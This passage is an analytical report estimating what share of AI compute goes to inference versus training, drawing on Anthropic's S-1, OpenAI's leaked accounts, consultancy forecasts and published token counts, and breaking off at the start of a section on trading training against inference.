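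The third-quarter figures are unaudited, and the prospectus has changed several times. The minimum that Anthropic owes Google for cloud capacity rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the original filing and the first amendment. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, still warns that its contents may change. The company priced its shares the next day, according to The Business Times. The final prospectus, which a company files after pricing, is the better source where its figures differ from the drafts.

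### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing, so outsiders depend on leaks for its financial figures. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to R&D and $2 billion (29%) to inference. For 2025, Epoch AI reads the evidence as a roughly even split between the two.

OpenAI's audited accounts are a firmer source for 2025. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the journalist Ed Zitron made them public and the Financial Times verified them. The paper treats the figures as "reported, not filed", which seems right. They show revenue of $13.07 billion and total costs of $34 billion. Dividing the reported cost of revenue, $7.5 billion, by the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute that year gives an upper limit of 46% for paid serving's share of that spending, close to Epoch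 AI's even split.

Free users matter far more at OpenAI than at Anthropic. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by August 2026, according to Sacra, and most of them pay nothing. If OpenAI counts free users' inference in its cost of revenue, all serving makes up at most 46%. If OpenAI books it under sales and marketing, as Anthropic appears to, 46% covers only paying customers and the full share is higher. For example, if OpenAI spent $2 billion on free users outside its cost of revenue, the share for all serving could reach 58%.

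The headline figures don't settle whether OpenAI's cost of revenue includes free users. They do limit what free users could cost, because after $7.5 billion for cost of revenue and about $19 billion for R&D, only about $7.5 billion remains for everything else, including advertising and administration. Cost of revenue was 57% of OpenAI's revenue, but a share that high doesn't show that free users are included. Anthropic's was 88% of revenue in the first half of 2025, when Anthropic seems to have booked free access elsewhere.

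The total compute bill is uncertain too. According to Cape Fear Advisors, about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue and close to half of its total costs went to Microsoft. The first share is about $6 billion, and the second would be $16 billion or more. The second amount is about as much as OpenAI's entire reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, even though OpenAI was also renting from Oracle and CoreWeave. Either Microsoft received money for something other than compute, such as a share of revenue, or the reported bill is too low. If the real compute bill was $20 billion, the ceiling on paid serving falls to 38%.

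OpenAI's compute bill also leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models, whereas Anthropic's bill includes the compute behind the clouds' sales of Claude. OpenAI used to receive 20% of Microsoft's revenue from those sales, but Epoch AI reports that it has received none since a renegotiation in April 2026, so this inference now adds to neither OpenAI's compute bill nor its revenue. A fair comparison between the two developers would add the compute Microsoft uses for these sales to OpenAI's accounts. If that compute was worth a quarter as much as OpenAI's own, which Epoch AI considers possible, serving would rise from 46% of OpenAI's own total to 57% of the combined total.

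| Developer and period | Compute bill ($bn) | Cost of revenue ($bn) | Paid serving, at most | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 7 | about 2 (inference) | 29% | Estimate from press reports |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | 2.33 | 1.02 | 44% | Company filing, unaudited |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 16.3 | 7.5 | 46% | Leaked audited accounts and a reported cloud bill |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 8.95 | 2.38 | 27% | Company filing, unaudited |

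The two developers had almost the same ceiling in 2025. OpenAI's share rose by about 17 points between 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic's fell by about 17 points between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Because a share can change this much in about a year, OpenAI's 2025 figure may not be a good estimate for 2026.

### The final run within R&D

Inference's share depends heavily on whether "training" means all R&D or only the final runs. Denain and Wu put final runs at 9.6% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024, or $480 million. OpenAI spent another $2 billion on inference that year, so inference was 81% of combined training and inference spending if only final runs count as training, and 29% if all R&D does.

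The estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute depends on Denain and Wu's assumptions about utilisation, and a large error in those would make the estimate equally wrong. For final runs to make up half of R&D compute, the estimates would have to be too low by a factor of five for OpenAI, four for Z.ai (12.3%) and 2.2 for MiniMax (22.6%). The finding that final runs are a minority is therefore least secure for MiniMax, though utilisation errors of that size would be unusual for pre-training.

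Z.ai and MiniMax have published more of their accounts than most developers because they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI divides each company's costs into R&D compute, other compute, staff and everything else, whereas it can't separate staff costs for Anthropic. "Other compute" is roughly serving, so an analyst doesn't have to estimate serving costs by subtracting support staff and payment fees from the cost of revenue.

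Epoch AI gives these categories as shares of total operating expenses, so they have to be converted to get shares of compute. If a developer spends 50% of its budget on R&D compute, 15% on other compute and 35% on staff and other expenses, serving accounts for 15 ÷ 65, or 23%, of its compute spending. The conversion also removes the effect of non-cash expenses such as stock-based pay, which Epoch AI includes in the total. These expenses can be enormous in the year a company goes public and would make every compute category look small.

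If the ratios from OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax (9.6% to 22.6%) apply to Anthropic's $5.93 billion R&D line, the company spent roughly $570 million to $1.34 billion on final runs in the first half of 2026, or 6–15% of its compute. This is a guess. The R&D line includes internal use, which may have grown a great deal since 2024, and the two Chinese developers work on a much smaller scale. But if the estimate is even roughly right, a rule that counts only the operations in a final run covers a small part of a developer's compute.

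### Leaked and filed figures

Anthropic's filing can be used to check leaked numbers, since many press reports covered the company beforehand. Epoch AI's spending breakdown used December 2025 reporting by The Information, a technology news site. Anthropic's own "optimistic" projection for the year was a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies costs of $9.7 billion. According to Daily Sabah, the filing showed an operating loss of $8.06 billion on revenue of $4.59 billion, so costs were $12.65 billion, 30% higher than projected.

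Much of the gap probably comes from how the loss is defined. The Information reported an EBITDA loss, which excludes depreciation (the gradual write-down of equipment). Companies that report an adjusted version often also exclude stock-based pay. The leaked revenue was within 2% of the filed number.

Press reports were also close on compute. They had put Anthropic's cloud compute at $6.8 billion for 2025. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, quotes the filed figure for computing capacity, $7.3 billion, from the Wall Street Journal. The 7% difference could simply be the data-centre rent, leases and energy that the company includes in compute and infrastructure.

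Anthropic is only one case, and the projection was made when most of the year's results were already known. Still, it suggests that leaked compute totals are more reliable than leaked losses. If OpenAI's $16.3 billion is too low by the same 7%, the ceiling on its paid serving share falls from 46% to 43%. We don't know where OpenAI records the cost of serving free users, and that could easily change its total serving share by ten points or more.

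## Estimating the split for the whole industry

Company accounts cover only a few developers, so estimates for the whole industry come mostly from consultancies and market researchers, who use different units and include different sets of chips. Both consultants and investors repeat an estimate that inference makes up two-thirds of AI compute in 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the 27% ceiling on paid serving in Anthropic's filing.

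### Where the two-thirds figure comes from

The consulting firm Deloitte predicted in late 2025 that inference would take roughly two-thirds of all compute in 2026, up from a third in 2023 and half in 2025. It cites only the World Economic Forum's *Scaling AI without breaking the grid* (2025), a short opinion article by Rodrigo Liang, chief executive of SambaNova. SambaNova designs chips for inference, so it gains if buyers expect inference to grow.

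Liang wrote that training had led inference by about 2 to 1 in 2023, and that there was an "emerging consensus" that the two would be equal in 2025. He gave no data and no unit, and he didn't say who had reached the consensus. The article appeared on 3 January 2025, so its figure for that year was a forecast. For 2026, Liang wrote only that inference would pull ahead by a widening margin. The two-thirds figure does not appear in his article, and Deloitte may have reached it by extending the trend from a third in 2023 to a half in 2025. Liang's article is also inconsistent about New York City's electricity use, which it puts at both 55 terawatt-hours a year and 10,000 gigawatt-hours a day. The first figure works out to about 150 gigawatt-hours a day.

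By August 2026, an investment firm was reporting the forecast as current. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) puts inference at roughly two-thirds of all AI compute "now", up from one-third in 2023.

The forecast implies that inference will grow much faster than training. Epoch AI expects the world's AI compute to roughly triple in 2026, as it did in 2025. If 100 units of compute in 2025 were split evenly between inference and training, and 300 units in 2026 are split 200–100, then inference quadruples while training only doubles. At Anthropic, however, R&D compute grew much faster than serving costs in the year to the first half of 2026. One company can't refute an industry forecast, but Anthropic is one of the largest users of AI compute, so other users would have to have shifted strongly toward inference for the forecast to hold.

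Deloitte describes inference as using models to answer questions and do tasks for businesses and consumers, which is close to serving. It also cites an Nvidia estimate that post-training, the work of improving a model after its initial training, uses 30 times as much compute in total as the initial training. If that is even partly right, development compute is also growing quickly. The two-thirds figure would then be easier to believe if it included the answers that models generate during reinforcement learning, but Deloitte's description seems to leave those out.

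### Estimates in power, money and servers

McKinsey's *The future AI workload* models data-centre demand in gigawatts. It puts inference at 20.9 gigawatts and training at 23.1 in 2025, which gives inference 48% of the AI total. Its figures for 2030 are 93.3 and 62.2, or 60% for inference. McKinsey has inference growing 35% a year and training 22%, and at those rates both reach about 28.2 gigawatts in 2026. That is earlier than McKinsey's phrase "by 2030" may suggest, and only about a year later than Liang put the crossover.

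McKinsey's estimate also seems to cover more than Epoch AI's chip count. The 16 million H100e operating at the end of 2025 would need 18.5 gigawatts for the computing equipment, or 22 to 28 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads, assuming 865 H100e per megawatt, Epoch AI's average for Anthropic's fleet. McKinsey puts AI demand at 44 gigawatts. The difference could be older hardware, AI work on ordinary servers, or capacity that customers have reserved but don't yet use. Any of these could have a different split from the chips that Epoch AI counts.

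Estimates based on spending give inference a higher share. The Futurum Group's *Inference Climbs to 71.7% of AI Platforms Infrastructure Spend by 2030* (2026) estimates that customers spent $23.1 billion on managed inference in 2025 and $16.3 billion on managed training, which makes inference 58.6%. Futurum, a market research firm, puts the share at 26.1% in 2022, with parity in 2024. Its figures cover services that companies buy from a provider, so they should exclude chips that Google, Meta or SpaceX use for themselves. They may also exclude some of the largest rental contracts. OpenAI alone spent about $8 billion on R&D compute in 2025, and Anthropic spent more than half of its $7.3 billion the same way. If Futurum had counted all of that as training, less than $5 billion would be left for all other customers. Its 58.6% therefore probably applies best to ordinary cloud customers. Even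 for them, spending on managed inference includes the provider's profit margin, which may make inference's share of spending higher than its share of the chips used.

*Aggressive Procurement of NVIDIA GB and Rubin Racks by North American CSPs* (2026), from the market research firm TrendForce, estimates that high-end training servers will make up about 55% of AI server shipments in 2026, which leaves at most 45% for inference servers. These categories describe what a server is designed for, but owners can use it for something else. TrendForce notes that Nvidia promotes its flagship systems for both training and inference. The figure also covers only new purchases, so it excludes servers already running.

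TrendForce's growth rates are easy to misread. It expects the "training computing power" that five large American cloud companies buy to rise by more than 56% in 2026 and their "inference computing power" to rise by about 122%. Both rates describe the same Nvidia servers. TrendForce rates them at 16-bit precision for training and at 4-bit precision for inference, and the 2025 totals (9 and 37) differ by a factor of about four, as one would expect from using a quarter of the bits. The 4-bit total grows faster because Nvidia has improved its newer chips most at low precision. None of this depends on what the cloud companies do with the servers. (TrendForce gives the totals in exaFLOPS, or billion billion operations a second, which must be a slip. Nine exaFLOPS at 16 bits is the speed of about 9,000 H100s, and these companies own millions.)

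A count of AI servers also misses inference that runs on general-purpose servers, as does an estimate in H100e. TrendForce's *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026* (2026) reports that Google and Microsoft are buying more of these servers to handle inference.

Two other claims mark the extremes. ABI Research's *Inside the Fast-Rising AI Inference Market* (2026) forecasts that inference will overtake training by 2033, although "by" may be as loose here as in McKinsey's text. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has written that AI energy use has "already shifted decisively from training to inference", according to the newsletter post *The IEA Weighs in*. The quotation gives no percentage, so "decisively" could mean 55% or 80%.

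| Source | Inference's share | Unit | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 33% in 2023, 50% in 2025, 67% in 2026 | Not stated | "All compute" | An executive's article; no source for 2026 |
| McKinsey | 48% in 2025, 60% in 2030 | Gigawatts | AI in data centres | Demand model |
| The Futurum Group | 59% in 2025, 72% in 2030 | Dollars | Managed cloud services | Market estimate, then forecast |
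| TrendForce | At most 45% in 2026 | Servers | New AI servers | Shipment forecast |
| ABI Research | Above 50% by 2033 | Power | AI data centres | Forecast |
| IEA, as quoted | Majority, no figure | Energy | AI | Unknown |

None of these is a measurement of what the world's chips are doing. The company accounts come closer to one.

### Reconciling the industry figures with the accounts

The accounts and the industry estimates can both be right if the rest of the industry uses its chips differently. Let d be the five largest developers' share of the world's compute and i the share of their compute that goes to inference. If inference takes a share T of all compute, its share of everybody else's is:

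(T − d × i) ÷ (1 − d)

Suppose the five developers use 45% of the world's compute and put 45% of that into inference, which is close to the upper limits on paid serving for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. Their inference then takes 20% of the world's compute. For inference to take half of the total, roughly the share Liang and McKinsey give for 2025, the other users would have to put 54% of their compute into it, which seems quite possible. For inference to take two-thirds, they would have to put in 84%.

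The 45% estimate for the developers is uncertain because three of the five have no usable financial accounts. Epoch AI thinks Google DeepMind used about 1 million of its roughly 1.58 million H100e for R&D at the end of 2025, which would leave 37% for inference. Meta and SpaceXAI sell much less access to their models than OpenAI, so their inference shares may be even lower. However, cost of revenue understates inference at any company that records the compute for free users elsewhere.

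The table below gives the share that other users would need for an industry total of two-thirds.

| Developers' share of world compute | 35% of it to inference | 45% of it to inference | 63% of it to inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 86% | 80% | 69% |
| 45% | 93% | 84% | 70% |
| 50% | 98% | 88% | 70% |

The 35% column is closest to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, with free users included. The bottom row allows for OpenAI and Anthropic growing faster than the industry. If both companies had ended up there in 2026, Deloitte's forecast would hold only if nearly every chip outside the five developers ran inference.

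The last column uses a broader definition of inference that includes generating answers during training. If that takes a third of the developers' R&D compute, inference takes 45% plus a third of the other 55%, or 63%, of their compute. The required share for everybody else drops to about 70%. So the broader definition alone closes about half of the gap between 84% and the 54% that an even split would need.

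### Who uses the other chips

Whether 84% is plausible depends on the roughly 9.9 million H100e, out of 16 million operating at the end of 2025, that the five developers did not use. The most evidence is available for the part used by Google's and Meta's other products. Epoch AI's medians leave about 0.74 million H100e for Google's search, advertising and similar work, and 0.83 million for Meta's recommender systems, or 1.6 million in total.

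Recommender systems probably use most of their compute for inference. Meta has said that it makes trillions of AI-powered recommendations a day and that it trains the models behind them on "thousands" of chips. A single run on 5,000 H100s would take 0.6% of the 0.83 million. Meta presumably has many such models and retrains them as people's interests change, so training could still take a substantial share.

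Google's and Meta's older statements about their workloads are a poor guide to the present. In early 2025 Meta said that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, which includes recommenders, but a few months later it began hiring heavily for its frontier AI division. Google said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025, but did not specify whether it meant power, dollars or operations. That figure also separates customers from internal use, so it does not show the split between training and inference.

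Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models use compute almost entirely for inference, and may have used up to 0.4 million H100e that OpenAI's own count doesn't include. Chinese companies owned about 0.8 million H100e of chips and used them both to develop and to serve models.

Inference on open-weight models is harder to estimate. Anybody who downloads a model and runs it unchanged does only inference, and Epoch AI thinks demand for these models may be surging. But the specialist companies that serve models are still small compared with the industry total of 9.9 million H100e. According to Activant Capital, two of these companies, Together AI and Fireworks, have each passed $1 billion in annual recurring revenue. If they spent all $2 billion on chips at $2 per H100e-hour, they could rent about 114,000 H100e, or 1% of the total. Much more open-weight inference may run inside ordinary companies and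 on the large clouds, where outsiders can't see it.

That leaves about 7.1 million H100e, most of it rented through clouds or used by the cloud companies themselves. The best evidence on how it is used comes from CoreWeave. According to Activant Capital, CoreWeave has confirmed that more than half of its fleet serves inference. CoreWeave is an imperfect sample because its two largest customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, provided 65% of its revenue in early 2026. OpenAI's part, 20% of revenue, belongs with the five developers. If OpenAI used half of that capacity for inference and CoreWeave's overall inference share was 55%, the share for its other customers would be 56%, so removing OpenAI makes little difference. Microsoft is harder to remove, since some of the capacity it rents may serve OpenAI's models too. Futurum's 58.6% inference share for managed cloud services is close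 to both figures.

Other users in this group raise the share of compute that goes to training. Smaller developers need compute for experiments before they have many customers. Epoch AI doesn't know how much compute Microsoft and Amazon use for their own frontier models, but says it could be a lot. Biology and robotics groups also train their own models. The group as a whole seems unlikely to reach 84% inference.

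### A range for the whole industry

Assigning each group a low, middle and high share produces an estimate for all the chips outside the five developers. These shares are judgements informed by the evidence above.

| Use outside the five developers, end of 2025 | Million H100e | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's and Meta's other products | 1.6 | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models | 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
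| Chinese companies | 0.8 | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Everything else | 7.1 | 45% | 60% | 75% |
| Total | 9.9 | 49% | 63% | 78% |

If the five developers use 45% of their 6.1 million H100e for inference, the middle column's values put 9.0 million of the industry's 16 million H100e, or 56%, on inference. The estimate falls to 44% with the developers at 35% and everything else at its low value, and rises to 69% with the developers at 55% and everything else at its high value. Either extreme would occur only if every guess were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the range is roughly 48–64%. Assuming a two-quarter installation lag puts the developers' share of compute at 47% and lowers the middle estimate only to about 55%.

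This range covers inference for customers and for companies' own products, as a share of installed H100e. It leaves out the answers that models generate during training. If those take a third of the five developers' R&D compute, counting them adds 7 points to the industry total. If they also take a fifth of the non-inference compute elsewhere, that adds nearly 5 more. The middle estimate then becomes 68%, about the same as Deloitte's figure, although Deloitte seems to have meant something narrower.

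The estimate is also for the end of 2025, and the split may have moved away from inference since then. If the five developers now have half of the world's compute and use 35% of it for serving, while everyone else stays at 63%, the industry-wide share would be 49%. This scenario rests heavily on Anthropic's accounts, because OpenAI's split for 2026 is not public.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the 7.1 million H100e in the "everything else" row. Moving its inference share by 15 points changes the industry total by nearly 7 points, whereas moving the five developers' share by 10 points changes it by less than 4. The range would probably narrow more if Amazon or Microsoft published what CoreWeave has disclosed than if OpenAI published a full set of accounts.

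## Checking the estimate against token volumes

The estimate that inference takes about 56% of the world's AI compute is based on shares assigned to groups of users, mostly by judgement. Token counts offer a separate check. Several companies and Chinese state bodies publish how many tokens models process, and these counts can be converted into numbers of chips if we know how many tokens a chip can handle. The conversion is difficult because tokens vary enormously in how much work they require.

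### From tokens to chips

The conversion is a single division:

chips = tokens per second ÷ (tokens per second per chip × utilisation)

Tokens per second per chip is the chip's throughput at full load. Utilisation in this formula is the share of that throughput that the chips average over a day. It is called the "load factor" here because earlier sections used "utilisation" for the fraction of a chip's peak arithmetic speed. If a service handles 1 million tokens a second, a fully loaded chip manages 1,000, and the load factor is 50%, the service needs 2,000 chips.

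The load factor is below 100% because traffic rises and falls while the number of chips stays the same. A provider whose average traffic is 60% of its peak can't get its load factor above 60% unless it fills the quiet hours with work that can wait.

A chip's throughput is higher than the speed a user sees, because the chip writes many replies at once. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, found that Chinese services wrote each reply at an average of 78 tokens a second in August 2026, according to *中国信通院：6 月国内词元日均消耗量约 500 万亿* (2026), a report on the technology news site IT之家. CAICT also puts China's token use at about 500 trillion a day, or 5.8 billion a second. Dividing that total by the speed of one reply would wrongly give 74 million chips, nearly twice the 39 million H100e that the world's chipmakers had probably sold by the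 end of September.

### Why some tokens cost more than others

The speed at which a chip writes tokens is limited mainly by how fast it can read from memory. Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters, stored at one byte each, and runs on a chip that can read 3 trillion bytes a second, slightly less than an H100. (A model this large needs several chips, but the result per chip is about the same if they share the work evenly.) The chip has to read all 100 billion bytes for each new token, which takes 33 milliseconds, so a single user gets 30 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token takes only 0.1 milliseconds at 2,000 trillion operations a second.

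Providers therefore batch requests, writing the next token of many replies in one pass through the parameters. With 30 users in a batch, the chip writes 900 tokens a second and spends about 3 of every 33 milliseconds on arithmetic, or 9% of its peak. Larger batches raise throughput until the chip runs out of memory for the users' conversations, but they also slow each user's reply, so a provider can choose between faster replies and cheaper ones. CAICT found that the same open-weight model could run almost twice as fast on one platform as on another, and attributed this mainly to differences in how the platforms speed up models, optimise them and control costs.

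Reading an input token takes less chip time than writing an output token, because the chip can process thousands of input tokens in one pass through the parameters, which keeps its arithmetic units much busier. If reading reaches 30% of peak speed and writing 10%, writing a token takes three times as much chip time as reading one.

Cached input takes even less compute. As a model reads, it produces intermediate results for each token, which it needs for every later token. A provider can store these results and load them when the same text comes back, with almost no new arithmetic. Agents benefit most because they usually send their whole history again at every step. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code and takes 20 steps, writing 200 tokens and receiving 800 tokens of tool results at each one. Over the task, the model takes in 390,000 tokens and writes 4,000,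 but only 25,200 of the input tokens are new. The other 364,800, or 93% of all the tokens in the task, can come from the cache.

If a cached token takes a twentieth as much compute as a new one and a written token takes three times as much, the task takes as much compute as reading 55,000 new tokens. Without a cache, it takes as much as reading 402,000, which is about seven times the compute for the same number of tokens.

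Model size matters at least as much, because the same chips can process about ten times as many tokens with a model of 20 billion active parameters as with one of 200 billion.

### What the published counts include

Google publishes two token counts, one for all its products and services and one for its model APIs. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reports a total of more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month "across our surfaces" in May, or about 105 trillion a day, which presumably includes the AI summaries in search results and the Gemini app. The model APIs processed 19 billion tokens a minute at the time, about a quarter of the total. Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) describes the API count as "direct API use by our customers", so most of Google's tokens seem to come from its own products.

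The API count is better for tracking change over time because its definition is narrower. It rose from 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to 10 billion in the fourth, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*. By late October 2026 it was nearly 32 billion, according to a statement by Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, in Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026).

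Google's monthly token total for all products can jump for reasons that have little to do with the number of chips. Google gave a figure of about 480 trillion in May 2025, and The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* cites 980 trillion for June. Google can't have doubled its chips in that time. It more likely extended AI features to more searches, or moved to models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. The Decoder argues that the total mostly reflects computing effort and is a weak measure of real usage. That would make it useful for estimating compute, but the total mixes cached, new and written tokens from models of different sizes, so it is a poor measure of computing effort too.

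OpenAI (2025) reported 6 billion tokens a minute on its API in October 2025. When it announced new funding in March 2026, it reported more than 15 billion a minute, or over 21 trillion a day. Neither figure covers ChatGPT, which had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reports a higher token volume than Google. Its Doubao models processed 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, up from 120 billion in May 2024, according to *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro* (李, 2026). Some companies also advertise tokens sold in advance. Global Times' *China’s daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026) reports that an Alibaba executive helped sell 100,000 monthly memberships of the company's QwenWork tool in 30 minutes, equivalent to about 2 trillion tokens. That is 20 million tokens per member, but many buyers probably won't use their full allowance.

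National counts of China's token use differ. Monitoring data from the National Data Administration, a government agency, put the country's use at 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, according to Global Times. For June, CAICT gives about 500 trillion, while the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), another state institute, gives "over 175 trillion", according to IT之家's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量* (2026).

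| Who | Date | Trillion tokens a day | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | May 2026 | 105 | Everything "across our surfaces" |
| Google, APIs | October 2026 | 46 | Customers' direct API use |
| OpenAI, API | March 2026 | over 21 | API only, without ChatGPT |
| ByteDance | June 2026 | 180 | Doubao models |
| China (National Data Administration) | March 2026 | 140 | National monitoring data |
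| China (CCID) | June 2026 | over 175 | National total |
| China (CAICT) | June 2026 | about 500 | National total |

CCID's national total is slightly below what ByteDance reports for its own models, so they must count different things. ByteDance may include tokens from its own apps, or from users abroad, that CCID leaves out. CAICT's figure avoids this problem, since it would put ByteDance at 36% of the national total. But CAICT also reports that use nearly quadrupled between December and June. At a steady pace, that would put March at about 250 trillion, well above the National Data Administration's 140 trillion. None of these sources says whether its figure includes cached input.

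### Google's tokens and Google's chips

Google is the best company for a worked example because it publishes a token total for all its products and Epoch AI has estimated how many chips Google has. In May 2026 that total was 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 1.2 billion a second.

Google publishes neither the size of its Gemini models nor the number of tokens each chip handles, so the throughput figures below are calculated from assumed model sizes, and no benchmark has confirmed them. In the middle case, the average token comes from a model with 60 billion active parameters, which needs 120 billion operations per token. An H100e then processes 5,000 new input tokens a second at 30% of its peak speed, and generates about 1,670 output tokens a second at 10%. Cached input tokens take a twentieth as much compute as new ones, so it can process 100,000 of them a second.

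Suppose 50% of the tokens are new input, 10% are written and 40% are cached. Out of every 1,000 tokens, the 500 new ones take 0.100 seconds, the 100 written ones 0.060 seconds and the 400 cached ones 0.004 seconds, for a total of 0.164 seconds. At that rate, an H100e processes 6,100 tokens a second. At a load factor of 50%, each one averages about 3,050, and Google would need 400,000 of them.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
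|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 20 billion | 60 billion | 200 billion |
| New / written / cached tokens | 25 / 5 / 70% | 50 / 10 / 40% | 80 / 20 / 0% |
| Share of peak speed, reading / writing | 30 / 10% | 30 / 10% | 20 / 5% |
| Full-load tokens per second per H100e | 34,500 | 6,100 | 625 |
| Load factor | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| H100e needed | 59,000 | 400,000 | 4.9 million |

The high estimate is more than 80 times the low one. Comparing them with Google's real capacity requires updating the end-of-2025 figures. Epoch AI's median estimates for that date were 3.4 million operating H100e at Google, about 1.58 million of them for Gemini models and research, including about 0.58 million for inference. If Google's fleet grew as fast as the world's, all three figures had risen by about 40% by mid-May, to 4.8 million, 2.2 million and 0.8 million.

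The high case can be ruled out because it would take slightly more than every chip Google had running, leaving none for training, advertising or Google Cloud customers. At least one of its assumptions must be wrong, and probably several. The low case is harder to rule out, because it would only mean that Gemini's inference needed about 7% of the chips that Epoch AI's figures allow for it.

The middle case uses about half of the 0.8 million. Several things could explain the rest. An average model of 120 billion active parameters would double the requirement and close the gap by itself. Video generation may take far more compute per token than text, and Google launched a new video model in May. The 0.8 million is also uncertain, because it comes from subtracting one rough estimate from another.

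Google's own staff could also account for some of the gap, if "surfaces" means only products. The best evidence on staff use comes from OpenAI, whose researchers each spend around $600 a day on tokens, and in some cases more than $7,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*. At the average market price ITPro gives for early September, 99 cents per million tokens, $600 buys about 600 million tokens. A thousand such researchers would use 0.6 trillion a day, or about 3% of the API traffic OpenAI reported in March 2026. They probably use more expensive models than the average customer, so they would get fewer tokens for the money but not necessarily use less compute.

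### China's totals

China publishes national figures for both computing capacity and tokens, so it should be possible to calculate inference's share directly. The country had 2.45 million PFLOPS of "intelligent" computing capacity at the end of July 2026, according to the business news site 每经网's *全国日均词元调用量实现千倍级增长* (2026). One PFLOPS is 1,000 trillion operations a second. The report does not give the arithmetic precision. The total equals about 1.2 million H100e if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic, or about 2.5 million if it refers to 16-bit.

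At the middle case's 3,050 tokens a second per H100e, serving CAICT's 500 trillion tokens a day would take 1.9 million H100e. This is 77% of China's capacity on the 16-bit reading and 153% on the 8-bit reading. Serving CCID's 175 trillion would take 0.66 million, or 27% and 54% respectively. The official data therefore imply that inference uses anywhere from about a quarter of China's capacity to more than all of it, even without counting uncertainty about throughput.

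Chinese services may well get more tokens from each chip than Google does. Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026) reports CAICT's finding that typical foreign models launched in 2026 cost about 8.7 times as much as Chinese ones on a comparable basis. Higher profit margins on the foreign models could explain part of that difference, but smaller or more efficient models in China probably explain some of it. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which a national capacity figure would not include.

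CCID also announced that China's AI systems were, for the first time, processing more data in inference than in training. This doesn't show that inference uses more compute. Training takes more operations per token, so inference can process most of the tokens with a small part of the operations.

### How far the counts can test a share

Token counts can't show what share of compute goes to inference. If a third of Google's 2.2 million Gemini H100e ran inference in May, each handled about 1,600 tokens a second on average, and if two-thirds did, about 800. Both figures are well inside the range of 250 to 21,000 that the low and high cases allow once the load factor is included. An outsider would need to know throughput to within a factor of two to tell the two shares apart.

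Comparing growth rates removes a company's unknown throughput from the calculation only if throughput stays constant, and it doesn't. Google's monthly token total rose 6.7 times between May 2025 and May 2026. If its compute tripled over that year, as the world's did, and throughput stayed constant, inference's share of its compute would have had to rise 2.2 times. A share of 37% would have become 82%, and any share above 45% would have passed 100%. Some of the growth must therefore have come from using less compute per token. Pichai (2026) gives direct evidence of this in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, saying that engineering and hardware improvements had cut the cost of answers in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, to its lowest since launch. He also said that Google was "supply constrained", so its token count, like Anthropic's spending on customers, reflects the chips it had available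 as well as demand.

Better reporting would narrow the range, though probably not enough. Liu Liehong, head of China's National Data Administration, said in November that the agency would improve standards for metering and billing tokens, according to 每经网's *国家数据局：积极拓展词元服务应用场景* (2026). If a standard made companies report new, written and cached tokens separately, the range in the Google example would shrink by a factor of about three. Model size accounts for a factor of ten, and developers of closed models rarely disclose the size of their models.

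## Projecting how the split will change

Company accounts and token counts show how developers divided their compute in the past, but a regulator writing rules now needs some idea of how they will divide it a few years ahead. A developer with a fixed number of chips gains by moving a chip between serving and development whenever it would be worth more in the other use. The split should therefore settle where one more chip would be worth the same in either use.

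### The value of one more chip

Suppose a developer has 100 megawatts of chips. Its best customers would use 30 megawatts and pay $50 million a year for each. Others would use 20 more at $30 million each, and any remaining customers would pay only $15 million. If the developer expects another megawatt of research to add $25 million to its later revenue, it should serve the first two groups and use the other 50 megawatts for research. Its serving capacity then earns an average of $42 million per megawatt, but moving another megawatt from research to serving would lose money, because it would bring in $15 million and give up $25 million.

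In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said that a megawatt of capacity costs $10–15 million a year and that Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million from one. Nobody outside the companies has a comparable figure for research, which brings in revenue later, through better models, or not at all.

Higher revenue per megawatt can push the split either way, because it makes each serving chip more valuable but also lets the developer cover its costs with fewer of them. A developer with 40 of its 100 megawatts in serving, at $35 million each, earns $1.4 billion. At $65 million each, about 22 megawatts would earn the same. Patel expects the need for fewer serving chips to be the stronger effect, because he thinks boards would rather build more capable AI than pay dividends. His host, Dwarkesh Patel (no relation),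 raised the investors' objection that a developer able to earn $100 billion from each of its 20 gigawatts would turn down $200 billion of revenue by moving another 10% of its compute into training.

### Trading training against inference

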